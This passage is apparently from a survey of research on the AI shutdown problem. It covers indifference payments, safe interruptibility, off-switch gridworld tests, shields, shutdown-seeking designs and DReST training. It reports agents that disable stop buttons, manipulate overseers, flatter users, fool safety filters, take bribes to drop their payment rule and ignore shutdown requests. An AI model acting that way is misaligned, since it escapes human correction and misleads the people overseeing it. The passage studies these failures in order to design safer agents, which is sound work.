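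Suppose each unit makes one object and the weights are equal. If the agent flips the switch whenever it has fewer than 10 units, it expects 10 paperclips in the first case and 5 staples in the second, for a score of 7.5. If the setting were independent of the amount of material, the score would be 5.5. The agent is managing the news again, because "given that" lets it count the switch's setting as evidence about how much material it has.

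Causal indifference, which Carey and Everitt credit to Jessica Taylor, avoids this. The agent imagines that somebody reaches in from outside and sets the button, while everything that came before stays the same. It then maximizes

E[U_N | do(no press)] + E[U_S | do(press)],

where "do" marks the imagined intervention. In the coin example, an intervention that keeps the button unpressed tells the agent nothing about the coin. Heads still has a probability of one half, so building the arm adds nothing. In the building-site example, the software that obeys shutdown commands scores 9.99 + 4 = 13.99, and the software that ignores them scores 10 − 1,000 = −990. The agent now keeps the machines under control.

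This formula contains no compensatory payment. Both cases have a fixed weight, so the agent cannot gain by making one of them more likely. But the weights may not match the real odds. With equal weights, the agent prepares for a press as if the chance were one in two, even if the real chance is one in a thousand.

### Interference that helps with the task

An indifferent agent has no reason to influence the button as an end in itself, but it may still do so when that helps with its task. The detour from the last section is an example. Carey studied it in the framework of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), where an agent tries to maximize a human's reward without knowing exactly what the human values. Such an agent treats instructions as evidence about those values, which should give it a reason to obey.

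That reason disappears if the agent's reward function contains certain mistakes. In Carey's game, one machine in ten is faulty. A reversed sign makes it always prefer a risky action to a safe one, whatever it learns about the human, and half of the time the human loses 50 from the risky action. A faulty machine accepts shutdown if there is even a slight penalty for going around the button, but goes around it if doing so gains it anything. The human then loses 50 in 5% of games and can gain at most 2 in the others, so no strategy gives a positive average.

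Holtman's agent was just as sensitive, even though it calculated its payment when the button was pressed. It pressed or disabled the button if doing so raised that step's car output by 1%, but left the button alone if doing so reduced output by 1%. Holtman recommends making the button hard to tamper with. For example, a remote centre could keep sending signed permission messages, and the agent would stop when they ceased. To disable this kind of button, the agent would have to forge or steal the signing key.

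An indifference payment protects people from manipulation less well than it protects a stop button from tampering, because manipulating people can also earn the agent reward in other ways. Suppose a chatbot earns reward for the time users spend with it, and flattery both lengthens conversations and makes users less likely to ask it to stop. A chatbot that is indifferent to being stopped gains nothing from making users less likely to stop it, but it still flatters them because longer conversations earn more reward.

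Carey and Everitt give a formal example of this. A human overseer wants the agent to shut down half of the time and, unless manipulated, asks for shutdown exactly when they want it. Manipulating the overseer raises the agent's normal reward, but a manipulated overseer sometimes fails to ask. An agent with an exact indifference payment manipulates the overseer and then obeys whatever instruction it receives, as does a causally indifferent agent. The overseer's average payoff is −0.25, which is worse than the 0 they would get by shutting the agent down.

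### Why indifference conflicts with sane betting

These failures might suggest that a better formula is waiting to be found. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* sets a limit on what any formula can do. It considers an agent that should pursue some utility function while remaining indifferent to an event, and shows that the agent cannot always meet both of these conditions without having circular preferences:

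- **Sane betting:** if two actions leave the event equally likely, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected utility.
- **Weak indifference:** if one action is better than another when the event happens, and also better when it doesn't, the agent prefers it.

The second condition means that the agent will not give up utility to change the event's probability.

The proof uses the example of a war between Northland and Southland. The agent can bet on either side but should be indifferent to who wins. A courier carries the bet to one of the countries and tries to persuade its king to surrender. This leaves that country with a 10% chance of winning. A correct bet pays 1, and the courier charges 0.1 to carry a bet against the country he visits.

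| Courier goes to | Bet on | Utility if Northland wins | Utility if Southland wins | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | Northland | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Northland | Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Southland | Southland | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Southland | Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 |

If the courier goes to Northland, sane betting requires the agent to prefer a bet on Southland to a bet on Northland, because 0.8 is more than 0.1. Weak indifference then requires it to prefer keeping that bet and sending the courier to Southland, which is better by 0.1 whoever wins. But with the courier in Southland, sane betting favours a bet on Northland. Weak indifference then favours keeping that bet and sending the courier to Northland, which is again better by 0.1 whoever wins. The agent is back to a bet on Northland with the courier in Northland, having preferred each option to the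 one before.

An agent with the adjusting term remains weakly indifferent, but it bets irrationally on whether its button will be pressed. Suppose it wants paperclips and is offered a sealed bet that has no effect on the button. The bet creates one paperclip if nobody presses the button and destroys a million if somebody does. The agent accepts, however likely a press is, because it plans as if there will be none.

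A reply to the proof questions whether sane betting is desirable. In its example, an AI system could raise human intelligence either through careful studies or with a virus that also makes people love the system and never want to shut it down. Both plans make a press very unlikely, so comparing those odds doesn't reveal that the virus manipulates people, and sane betting favours the virus because it works sooner.

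The reply proposes a weighted form of causal indifference and accepts that such an agent would be irrational in some way. In the war example, with equal weights on the two outcomes, a bet on the country the courier visits scores 0.5 and a bet against it scores 0.4. The agent therefore makes the first bet, which has an expected utility of 0.1, when it could have had 0.8.

### How much of the problem remains

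Some defenders of indifference think that a payment calculated when the button is pressed already solves the narrow problem of switching an agent from one goal to another without giving it a reason to control the switch. Holtman proves that, under certain conditions, an agent with such a payment pursues its old reward before the press, apart from avoiding the fine, and its new reward afterwards. This covers the first and fifth desiderata of Soares and colleagues, which are that the agent shuts down when told to and otherwise does its normal task.

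Holtman argues that the agent can also meet the other three desiderata, but the case for them is weaker. The argument that the agent won't prevent or cause a button press depends on making the button hard to tamper with. The argument that it will build only agents that obey shutdown commands depends partly on an expectation that capable agents will prefer helpers they can redirect. Holtman also notes a later example of an agent that meets every desideratum and still lobbies for other reasons.

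The proof also assumes that the agent keeps its reward function. In one simulation, an outsider offered the agent free petrol cars to delete its payment rule. The agent refused four cars but accepted six, then resumed lobbying. With an added penalty of 10,000 for changing its reward function, it refused until the offer reached 5,006 cars.

Causal indifference better meets the requirement about other agents because it gives weight to what happens after a press. But it meets the fifth desideratum less fully, since the agent puts effort into preparing for shutdown instead of its task. Soares and colleagues had already noticed this tension, and they leave open how much effort an agent should put into preserving its shutdown behaviour.

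Part of the disagreement is about which problem needs solving. In a comment under *Double Corrigibility*, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute explains that the institute uses "corrigibility" for a broad and still vague problem, and that utility indifference was only one attempt at it. The broad problem includes keeping people well enough informed to know when to press the button, and neither kind of indifference gives an agent a reason to do that. Carey and Everitt suggest directly requiring the agent to ensure that people ask for shutdown whenever carrying on would be worse for them. But checking this requirement exactly takes the human's true utility function, and a designer who had that could give it to the agent instead.

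## Interruptions, early endings and safety overrides in reinforcement learning

The agents in the last two sections plan ahead, so they can predict what they would lose from an interruption. A reinforcement learning agent learns this from experience. Whether it then resists interruption depends on how its learning algorithm handles the interrupted steps, and some algorithms prevent resistance without any payment to the agent.

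### Learning from interrupted experience

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting a box indoors and 1 for carrying one in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it rains, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it back inside. A trip outside therefore earns only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers care more about the outdoor job.

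To avoid this, Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change of policy. When the operator presses a button, the agent follows an interruption policy, such as stopping or stepping back from a cliff, and its records look as if it had chosen those actions itself. Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible when it still learns to act as well as it would if nobody were going to interrupt it again.

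Two classic value-based algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, differ on this. Both keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. After each step, they move this estimate towards a target made up of the reward r and the discounted value of the next situation, s′:

- Q-learning: r + γ · (the highest Q(s′, a′) of any action a′)
- Sarsa: r + γ · Q(s′, the action actually taken next)

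Q-learning is "off-policy", meaning it can learn the value of the best policy while the agent follows a different one. Sarsa is "on-policy" and learns the value of what the agent actually does, including what an operator makes it do.

Suppose a robot reaches the end of a corridor, where going on is worth 10 and standing still is worth 2. Half of the time, an operator makes it stand still. Without discounting, Q-learning assigns the corridor a value of 10, and Sarsa assigns it 6, the average of 10 and 2. If a detour that avoids the operator is worth 9, a robot using Sarsa takes it, while a robot using Q-learning stays with the corridor.

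Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not. In their counterexample, the discount factor γ is 0.5, and the agent can earn 0.9 per step where nobody interrupts it or 1 per step where somebody might. Without interruptions, the option that earns 1 per step is worth 2, and the one that earns 0.9 is worth 1.8. But if at least half of the interruptions take effect, the option with the higher reward is worth at most 1.75, so Sarsa learns to stay where nobody can interrupt it.

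A small correction called Safe Sarsa solves this. When an operator overrides the agent, the update uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the action the operator imposed. In the corridor, this raises the target for an interrupted step from 2 to 10. The extra 8 is what the agent lost through the interruption, so the correction works like an indifference payment inside the update rule. Q-learning needs no such correction, which is why Armstrong's general formula gives it a payment of zero.

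The proofs assume that the agent tries every action in every situation infinitely often, which constant interruptions could prevent. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let some button presses fail, and make failures rarer over time. In one of their schedules, a press at step t takes effect with probability 1 − c/log t. If c is 1, about 7% of presses still fail after a million steps, which seems high for an emergency stop. *Enter the Matrix* objects that designers would have to find a suitable schedule by experiment.

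Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker version of the result for an ideal agent that learns to act well in any deterministic, computable environment. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) adapts the definition to several agents that learn together. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether methods that search for a policy directly are as easy to correct, which matters for language models because developers mostly train them with policy gradients. Scheduled interruptions are another open problem. A robot that stops at 2 a.m. every night should put down what it is carrying beforehand, but a safely interruptible robot acts as if the interruption won't come.

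### The off-switch test

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a small test of safe interruptibility. An agent on a grid earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 per step. The direct route crosses a tile that has a 50% chance of freezing the agent until the episode (one run of the task) ends after 100 steps. A longer route passes a button that disables the tile.

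According to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses this grid, the direct route takes 8 steps and the detour takes 12. The agent therefore scores 42 on the direct route if it gets through and −100 if it freezes, an average of −29. It always scores 38 if it presses the button first. An exact indifference payment would be 142 per interruption, but any payment above 134 would make the agent leave the button alone, because the detour lowers its score by 4.

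Leike and colleagues trained two agents without paying them for interruptions. A2C, an on-policy agent that uses policy gradients, learned to press the button. Rainbow, an off-policy agent based on Q-learning, ignored the interruptions, as the theory predicts. However, Rainbow's code had to be changed so that, when the tile overrode the agent's move, the program updated the value of the move the tile imposed. Otherwise, the freeze would have counted against the move the agent had proposed.

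Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, show that designers need more than the distinction between on-policy and off-policy algorithms to choose between them. They tested four algorithms on the off-switch grid: two on-policy versions of Sarsa, Q-learning, and an evolution strategy, which tries out whole policies and keeps those with a high total reward. "Empirical" Sarsa updates on the action that the agent carries out next, while "virtual" Sarsa updates on an action drawn from the agent's own policy, much as Safe Sarsa does.

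| Algorithm | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

The last column comes from another grid, where a bottle of whisky gives the agent a small reward but makes many of its later moves random. Here the agent should account for the change to its actions. The algorithms that ignored the off switch also ignored the effects of the whisky, so an agent that ignores interruptions may also ignore damage to its own controls. Langlois and Everitt point out that designers can get the right behavior in both grids if they treat the interruption as an override and the whisky's effects as part of the environment.

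The newest test, in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026), gave four language models a text version of the off-switch grid without explaining the goal or the rewards. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41.3 for safe behaviour, about as high as possible. But its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption tile for something to collect. After freezing there, it concluded that the item "must have been picked up". The two GPT models had negative scores, which means they often failed to reach the goal even when nothing stopped them. Both results are weak evidence about whether a model would accept an interruption it understood.

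### Hiding the interruption from the agent

In *Enter the Matrix*, Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison consider giving the agent reward during an interruption, but they point out that the right amount is hard to calculate and has to be credited to the right situations. They instead propose a button that connects the robot's sensors and controls to a simulation of its task. An operator can then steer the real robot to safety while the learning program continues the task in the simulation and receives the reward it would have received without the interruption. In effect, the simulation calculates the indifference payment step by step.

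They tested this on a grid where a robot using Q-learning earns 10 for each step it spends in a blue cell and loses 1 for each step elsewhere. A simulated person regularly presses the button and moves the robot away. The robot can also disable the button. Its totals over 1,000 steps were:

| Set-up | Total reward | Disables the button? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody presses the button | 9,967 | No |
| Presses begin after training | 5,655 | No |
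| Presses during training | 9,945 | Yes |
| Presses during training, with simulation | 9,967 | No |
| The same, with an abrupt return to the real world | 9,758 | No |

By disabling the ordinary button, the robot lost only 22 points and avoided losing more than 4,000. Even the Q-learning robot resisted interruption in this experiment, because button presses moved it away from its work and it lost reward while walking back. The theorem covers overrides that the agent records as its own actions, so it doesn't apply to a robot that learns from an unexplained move across the grid.

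The return from the simulation creates the same problem. If the program suddenly regains control of a robot that is far from the blue cell, it loses reward on the way back. Riedl and Harrison therefore make a copy of the program that cannot learn, and the copy moves the real robot back while the original stays in the simulation. The original takes over when the robot reaches a place that gives the highest reward it has ever received. In the main experiment, the robot left the button alone even without this gradual return. But when Riedl and Harrison moved the button by one cell and removed the penalty for being outside the blue cell, the robot disabled the button every time unless they used the gradual return, which prevented this.

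The gradual return could itself lead to payment seeking. Suppose the simulated robot is in a poor position when the real one reaches the blue cell. The program then jumps from that position to the blue cell, and Q-learning raises its estimate of that position's value. Riedl and Harrison expect the reward lost by walking to the button to outweigh this gain. In their main grid, the robot gets 11 less reward for each step outside the blue cell than for each step inside it.

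They offer no general proof and warn that the robot may learn to get itself interrupted if the task is easier in the simulation than in reality. It might also have a reason to seek interruption if the operator usually carried it towards its work. The method also fails if the agent can inspect and change the code that switches it to the simulation.

### When an early ending pays

Developers often stop training episodes after a fixed time, even if the task could go on. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the algorithm shouldn't treat such a cut-off as a real ending. Instead, it should add the estimated value of the situation in which the episode stopped. The target for the last step changes from r to

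r + γV(s′).

Suppose a walking robot earns 1 per step and γ is 0.99, so its continuation value is about 100. The last step is worth 1 if the algorithm treats the cut-off as an ending, but 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100 with the correction, the same as any other step. The added amount is the discounted reward the agent expected from carrying on, so the correction can be read as an indifference payment, though Pardo and colleagues proposed it to improve value estimates.

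The correction should apply only to endings the agent did not cause. If the robot falls over and the algorithm adds 99 to its last step, the robot has no reason to stay upright. Errors in the estimate are also more serious if the agent can trigger the cut-off, for example by wandering out of bounds, because it then gains by doing so wherever the estimate is too high. When a deadline is part of the task itself, Pardo and colleagues recommend showing the agent how much time is left.

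An ordinary ending brings no further reward, so it is worth 0. In most tasks that is less than the value of continuing, but it is more when the agent expects to lose reward by continuing. Suppose an agent loses 1 per step and earns 10 at a goal 30 steps away. Reaching the goal gives a total of −20. If the agent can also walk 3 steps to a cliff and jump for a penalty of 5, that gives a total of −8, so the best policy is to jump. The designer meant the step penalty to make the agent hurry, but it also makes jumping worth 12 more than reaching the goal.

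Imitation learning can produce this incentive by accident. In one common method, a second network estimates the probability D that an expert took a given step, and the agent gets a higher reward when D is higher. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, point out that the formula for this reward can matter more than the expert's behaviour. The reward −log(1 − D) is always positive, so the agent gains by keeping the episode going, whereas log D is always negative, so the agent gains by ending it. When D is 0.5, the two formulas give 0.69 and −0.69 per step. They address this by also learning a reward for the state after the ending, instead of leaving it at zero. The agent then gets a higher reward for ending an episode only when the expert would have ended it.

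Victoria Krakovna's list of specification-gaming cases, in which AI systems exploit badly specified goals, includes an agent that killed itself at the end of the first level of the video game *Road Runner* to avoid losing in the second. Orseau and Armstrong mention the opposite case, a program that learned to pause *Tetris* forever so that the game would not end in a loss.

### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

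Extra reward can distort behaviour long before an episode ends. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal and rewarded it for getting closer, but did not penalize it for moving away. The agent learned to ride in circles near the start. If the bonus is 1 per metre and each lap goes 10 metres towards the goal and 10 metres back, the agent earns 10 per lap without ending any closer to the goal.

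Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, give a condition that rules this out. The designer assigns each situation a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds this bonus when the agent moves from s to s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

For the bicycle, the potential could be minus the distance to the goal. Without discounting, the agent then gains 10 on the way towards the goal and loses 10 on the way back, so a lap earns nothing. More generally, each potential is added on arrival and subtracted on departure. Over an episode of T steps, everything cancels except

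γᵀΦ(last situation) − Φ(first situation).

If the potential at the end is zero, the only remaining term depends on where the agent started. The bonus therefore changes every policy's total reward by the same amount and leaves the best policy unchanged. Ng and colleagues also prove that no other kind of bonus based on the agent's moves is guaranteed to preserve the best policy in every environment.

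Language models can fall into similar loops. In another of Çağatan and Zhao's grids, a boat is supposed to complete laps and earns reward for crossing arrow tiles. GPT-5-mini stepped onto one arrow tile, stepped back and repeated this for the rest of the run. It averaged a reward of 9.4 per run, less than the 24.1 averaged by Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which completed laps. Unlike the bicycle agent, whose loop increased its reward, GPT-5-mini seems to have settled on the first source of reward it found.

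A payment for interruption usually cannot meet the condition of Ng and colleagues, because its purpose is to change the best policy. The coffee robot gets a reward of 9 by blocking its stop button and 0 by accepting the stop. A potential-based bonus would change both totals by the same amount, so the robot would still block the button. The method is more useful for other bonuses the agent earns along the way, since it keeps them from making interruption more or less attractive. But the potential must also be zero after an interruption. If an operator stops the agent where the potential is 8 and the program never subtracts it, the agent keeps 8 as an accidental payment for being stopped.

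### Shields as hidden payments

A shield is a separate program that replaces an agent's unsafe action with a safe one. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) build shields from a formal safety rule and a rough model of the environment. A shield for a water tank, for example, opens the inlet before the tank can run dry. When the shield replaces an action, the designer has to decide whether the learning algorithm should credit the agent's original action with the reward that followed, ignore that action, or penalize it.

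Crediting the unsafe action with the reward that follows the shield's correction can give the agent a reason to rely on the shield. Suppose a delivery robot can steer around a hole itself for a reward of 3, or drive straight at the hole and let the shield steer. If the shield steers better and the robot then receives 5, its best choice is to drive at the hole. Alshiekh and colleagues acknowledge that unsafe choices can be part of the best policy under this design, but they consider this harmless as long as the shield stays in place, because it blocks every unsafe action.

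Crediting can even help the agent learn. In one of their experiments, a robot had to visit two regions of a grid without hitting the walls or another moving robot. Depending on the version, it gave the shield either one action or a ranked list of three, and the shield carried out the first safe one. The robot learned the best route only in the version with three actions and no penalty, and learned worse routes in the others.

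**Ignoring** the unsafe action means updating only the value of the action that the shield carried out. This is the same rule that made Rainbow indifferent to interruptions. The designer of an off switch wants the agent to learn nothing from the override. But if the shield will later be removed, the agent needs to learn which actions are dangerous, and a blocked action may look attractive because the agent has never experienced its consequences.

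**Penalizing** the unsafe action should teach the agent to avoid it. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on a two-player version of the computer game *Snake*. Their agent received 100 for winning, −100 for losing and −50 for a tie, as well as 10 for each apple it ate. Some agents also received −100 for each action that the shield blocked. A strict shield blocked actions with more than about a 1% risk of a crash in the near future, and a lenient one blocked only those with a risk above 50%. After training, each agent played 1,000 games without a shield and another 1,000 with the strict one:

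| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Strict shield, no penalty | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield, with penalty | 776 | 919 |
| Lenient shield, with penalty | 741 | 925 |

The shielded agents earned more during training, but they relied on the shield. Penalties closed less than half of the gap between them and the agent trained without a shield. Könighofer and colleagues suggest this is because the penalty applied to moves that might lead to a crash later, which made the danger harder to learn than a crash would have. The agent without a shield had crashed many times and learned from it.

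A penalty also gives the agent a reason to get past the shield unnoticed. Langlois and Everitt mention an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to produce inputs that fooled a trained action filter.

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, had more success with a stricter design. When their system overrides the agent, a backup policy takes the real robot to safety, but the system records the episode for the agent as having ended with a reward of −1. The agent receives nothing that the backup policy earns afterwards, so an override carries no hidden reward.

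They prove that any penalty, however small, makes the best policy avoid overrides if the agent always has at least one action that the system would allow. This is because rewards in their model are never negative, so an agent that keeps choosing allowed actions gets at least 0 from that point on, while an override gives it less than 0. If a situation offers no allowed action, however, no fixed penalty is guaranteed to work. For example, an agent might accept a penalty of 5 in such a situation if it earns 10 on the way there.

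The assumption about rewards also matters. If the agent lost 1 per step and had 30 steps left, it would lose less by taking a single override penalty of 1 than by carrying on, so it would seek the override, just as the agent in the earlier example jumped off the cliff. A designer who uses step penalties would need to make the override penalty larger than the most the agent could lose by carrying on.

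An agent that avoids overrides can also lose some reward, because the best policy might trigger them. Wagener and colleagues show that this loss is at most 2P/(1 − γ), plus any error in training, where γ is the discount factor and P is the discounted probability that the best policy would trigger an override. If γ is 0.99 and P is 0.05, the loss before training error is at most 10 out of a possible 100.

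In Wagener and colleagues' experiments with two simulated robots, this method caused far fewer safety violations during training than three standard alternatives, and most versions remained safe after the overrides were removed. The exception was a version that used a simple rule for the "half-cheetah", a two-legged running robot that had to keep part of its body within a certain height range. The rule prevented every violation during training, but the robot was consistently unsafe without it. Wagener and colleagues think the rule probably left the robot with no allowed action in some situations, so it could not learn from the penalty to behave safely.

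## Training agents to seek shutdown or to be neutral about it

An indifference payment has to match what the agent would otherwise earn, and designers may struggle to find that amount and keep it up to date. They could avoid the problem by changing what the agent wants. One proposal is to make shutdown its only goal and have it work for the chance to shut down. Another is to train it to have no preference about how long it runs.

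### Making shutdown the goal

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose building AI systems whose only final goal is to be shut down, and which would stop at once if left alone. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an earlier result by Martin and colleagues, in which every situation brings a negative reward except shutdown, which brings 0. The agent's best policy is then to shut down immediately, which is fairly safe but means that it does no work. Step penalties similarly made jumping off the cliff the best policy in the earlier example.

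Goldstein and Robinson therefore put obstacles between the system and its off switch. For example, people could lock the shutdown button in a safe and open it once the system has finished its tasks. In effect, Goldstein and Robinson accept payment seeking and try to control its cost, k, so that doing the task is the easiest way for the system to get itself shut down.

Goldstein and Robinson argue that shutdown is easier to specify than most goals. Designers could define it as computing use falling below a threshold, and train the system by giving it a large reward whenever it presses a shutdown button. They expect this to be considerably easier than training a system to balance its goals as precisely as utility indifference requires.

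A system that seeks shutdown also stops acting once it succeeds, so it can't keep using resources to make sure it has met its goal. A system with the goal of making a thousand paperclips, by contrast, might use ever more resources to recount them or to make more in case it had miscounted.

The obstacles can also work as a tripwire. If the system can open the safe early only by breaking a code, a system that learns to hack should use this skill to switch itself off. Its operators would learn from the shutdown that it had become dangerous.

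The main objection is that the system might do harm to make people press the shutdown button. Soares and colleagues raised the same objection to overly large payments. Even if the system did no harm, people might have to switch it off so often that they got little work from it.

Goldstein and Robinson reply that this is a fault in the obstacles, which designers can correct. Suppose a system that should draw cute animals produces disturbing pictures so that people will turn it off. The designers turn it off, then build the next version so that misbehaving is a worse way to reach its goal than drawing. One way to do this is a "slow shutdown", which keeps the system running for a while with so little computing power that it can do almost nothing.

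Suppose the system values shutdown at 100, the effort of drawing animals at −20, and alarming people at −5. It gets 80 by working and 95 by misbehaving. If misbehaving brings only a slow shutdown, which it values at 60, it gets 55 that way and does better by working.

This reply assumes that people can recover from the first failure, as they can from disturbing pictures but perhaps not from an attack on a power grid. Goldstein and Robinson accept that it might be impossible to design adequate obstacles for a superintelligent system. They also suggest giving systems the shutdown goal only during development and replacing it before release, although the released system would then lack the tripwire.

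Training could also produce a slightly different goal, such as pressing the shutdown button, and the system might then disconnect the button so that it could keep pressing it. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) warn in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* that a shutdown-seeking system might do serious harm to make sure nobody could ever turn it back on. Goldstein and Robinson themselves note that such a system may resist attempts to remove its shutdown goal.

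### Thornley's theorem

A shutdown-seeking agent prefers to be off, so it tries to cause a press of its shutdown button. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves the theorem mentioned earlier, that a preference in either direction leads to interference. The agent in the theorem can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. Its choice changes the probability of a press but not what follows a press or the lack of one.

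The theorem does not require the agent to assign numbers to outcomes, so it covers more agents than the results of Soares and colleagues. It applies to any agent that meets six conditions, which Thorstad lists:

- Its preference between two options does not depend on what else is available.
- If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- It prefers a higher chance of an outcome it likes more.
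- It does not mind a shift in probability between outcomes it is indifferent between.
- It plans ahead by predicting its own later choices.
- It does not care in itself whether it has tampered with the button.

Thornley adds two theorems. One suggests that agents discriminating enough to be useful will often have a preference about whether the shutdown button is pressed. The other shows that the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up now to influence whether the button is pressed later.

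Thorstad doubts that these results show much about agents that people have asked to stop. A request to shut down is evidence that carrying on would go badly, so it could change which outcome the agent prefers. For example, Thorstad's dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. This argument depends on the agent caring what people want, whereas Thornley is looking for a safeguard that works even if the agent doesn't. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested seven current models. None always obeyed shutdown requests, although all of them could check that a request was genuine.

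### Having no preference about the length of a run

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, looks for a solution by questioning the assumption that the agent's preferences are complete. If they are complete, an agent that is indifferent between stopping and carrying on will prefer carrying on as soon as that option improves slightly. This is why an indifference payment has to be so exact.

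Incomplete preferences are less sensitive to small improvements in one option. In Thornley's example, a person chooses at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always chooses mint with chips over plain mint. No set of scores fits these choices, because pistachio would have to score the same as both kinds of mint.

Thornley proposes training agents to have "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", or POST. A trajectory is one possible run of the agent, from start to shutdown. If two runs are equally long, a POST agent that wants paperclips always chooses the one with more. If their lengths differ, it chooses at random, however many paperclips each run contains.

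One worry is that such an agent could make a series of trades and end up paying for something it could have had for free. It might then complete its preferences to protect itself. Thornley answers that the agent can avoid these losses by making a plan and sticking to it.

An agent that chooses at random between shorter and longer runs need not resist shutdown half of the time. An agent at work rarely picks the length of its run directly. Its actions usually change the odds of different lengths, and Thornley argues that a POST agent will not give up anything to change those odds. Thornley and colleagues compare an agent that did so to a person who tosses a coin to make a decision and then pays to bias the coin.

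The agent instead compares its options separately for each length. If resisting shutdown makes the result worse for at least one length and better for none, it does not resist. This argument assumes that the agent loses something by resisting. If it could block the button without losing anything, nothing in its preferences would stop it.

A neutral agent of this kind behaves as if it could not affect its chances of being shut down. It still takes into account how its shorter runs turn out, unlike an agent with an indifference payment, which plans as if nobody will press the button.

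### The DReST reward

To train agents this way, Thornley and colleagues designed a reward called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. It works as follows:

1. The agent attempts the same task many times. It cannot remember earlier attempts or tell which attempt it is on.
2. In each attempt, it earns an ordinary reward, which the program divides by the most it could have earned in a run of that length.
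3. The program multiplies the result by a factor that is smaller the more often the agent has already chosen that length.

In their grid worlds, the agent collects coins, and the reward for a coin of value c in attempt i is

β^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here N is the number of earlier attempts in which the agent chose this length, k is the number of lengths available, m is the most it could collect in a run of this length, and β is a constant between 0 and 1.

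Suppose β is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent always collects as much as possible, so that c/m adds up to 1 in each attempt. If it keeps choosing short runs, its next reward changes like this:

| Attempt | Short runs so far | Reward for another short run | Reward for a long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.90 | 1.11 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.85 | 1.17 |

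An agent that chooses the short run four times earns 3.70 in total, while one that chooses each length with probability one half earns an average total of 4.01. Alternating would earn it 4.11, but the agent cannot alternate because it does not know what it chose last time. Over 64 attempts, as Thornley and colleagues used, an agent earns 18.8 by always choosing the same length and 66.9 by choosing at random.

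The best policy under DReST provably chooses all episode lengths equally often and collects as much as possible in each. Standard value-based methods cannot learn a random policy, so the experiments used a policy-gradient method. DReST therefore suits the training that developers mostly use for language models, whereas the safe interruptibility results cover Q-learning and a corrected version of Sarsa.

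In one grid, a run lasted 4 steps, or 8 if the agent pressed a button. Agents with an ordinary reward nearly always pressed the button and then collected a coin worth 3. DReST agents pressed it about half the time, collecting the same coin when they did and a coin worth 2 when they didn't.

Designers may not know m, the most an agent could earn in a run of a given length, so Thornley and colleagues also tried leaving out the division by m. They fixed one coin's value at 1 and varied the value of the other, which was available only in runs of a different length. Whenever the second coin was worth between 0.1 and 10, the agents still chose the less common length at least 11% of the time. A rough estimate of m should therefore be enough. By comparison, the safe range for an indifference payment was only a few per cent wide when the agent lost little by manipulation.

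### Tests on neural networks and language models

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on many grids with two policy-gradient methods, PPO and A2C, and tested them on new grids. They measured neutrality on a scale from 0, where the agent always chooses the same run length, to 1, where it chooses two lengths equally often. They measured usefulness as the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length of its run.

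| Method | Reward | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ordinary | 0.00 | 0.667 |
| PPO | DReST | 0.75 | 0.742 |
| A2C | Ordinary | 0.00 | 0.635 |
| A2C | DReST | 0.77 | 0.742 |

Cullen and colleagues put these gains in usefulness at 11% for PPO and 18% for A2C, though the rounded A2C scores give 17%. The ordinary agents did better than the DReST agents on the training grids. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random kept the DReST agents from overfitting to those grids.

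A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* covers two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each training question described a task and offered a better and a worse result for both a short and a long run. In one question, the model had to write a policy memo that would score 7 or 6 if it kept the default shutdown time, and 10 or 8 if it requested extra time.

Before training, Qwen chose a long run with probability 0.995 and Llama with probability 0.789. After DReST training, these probabilities were 0.487 and 0.502 on new kinds of task, and both models almost always chose the better result for the length they picked.

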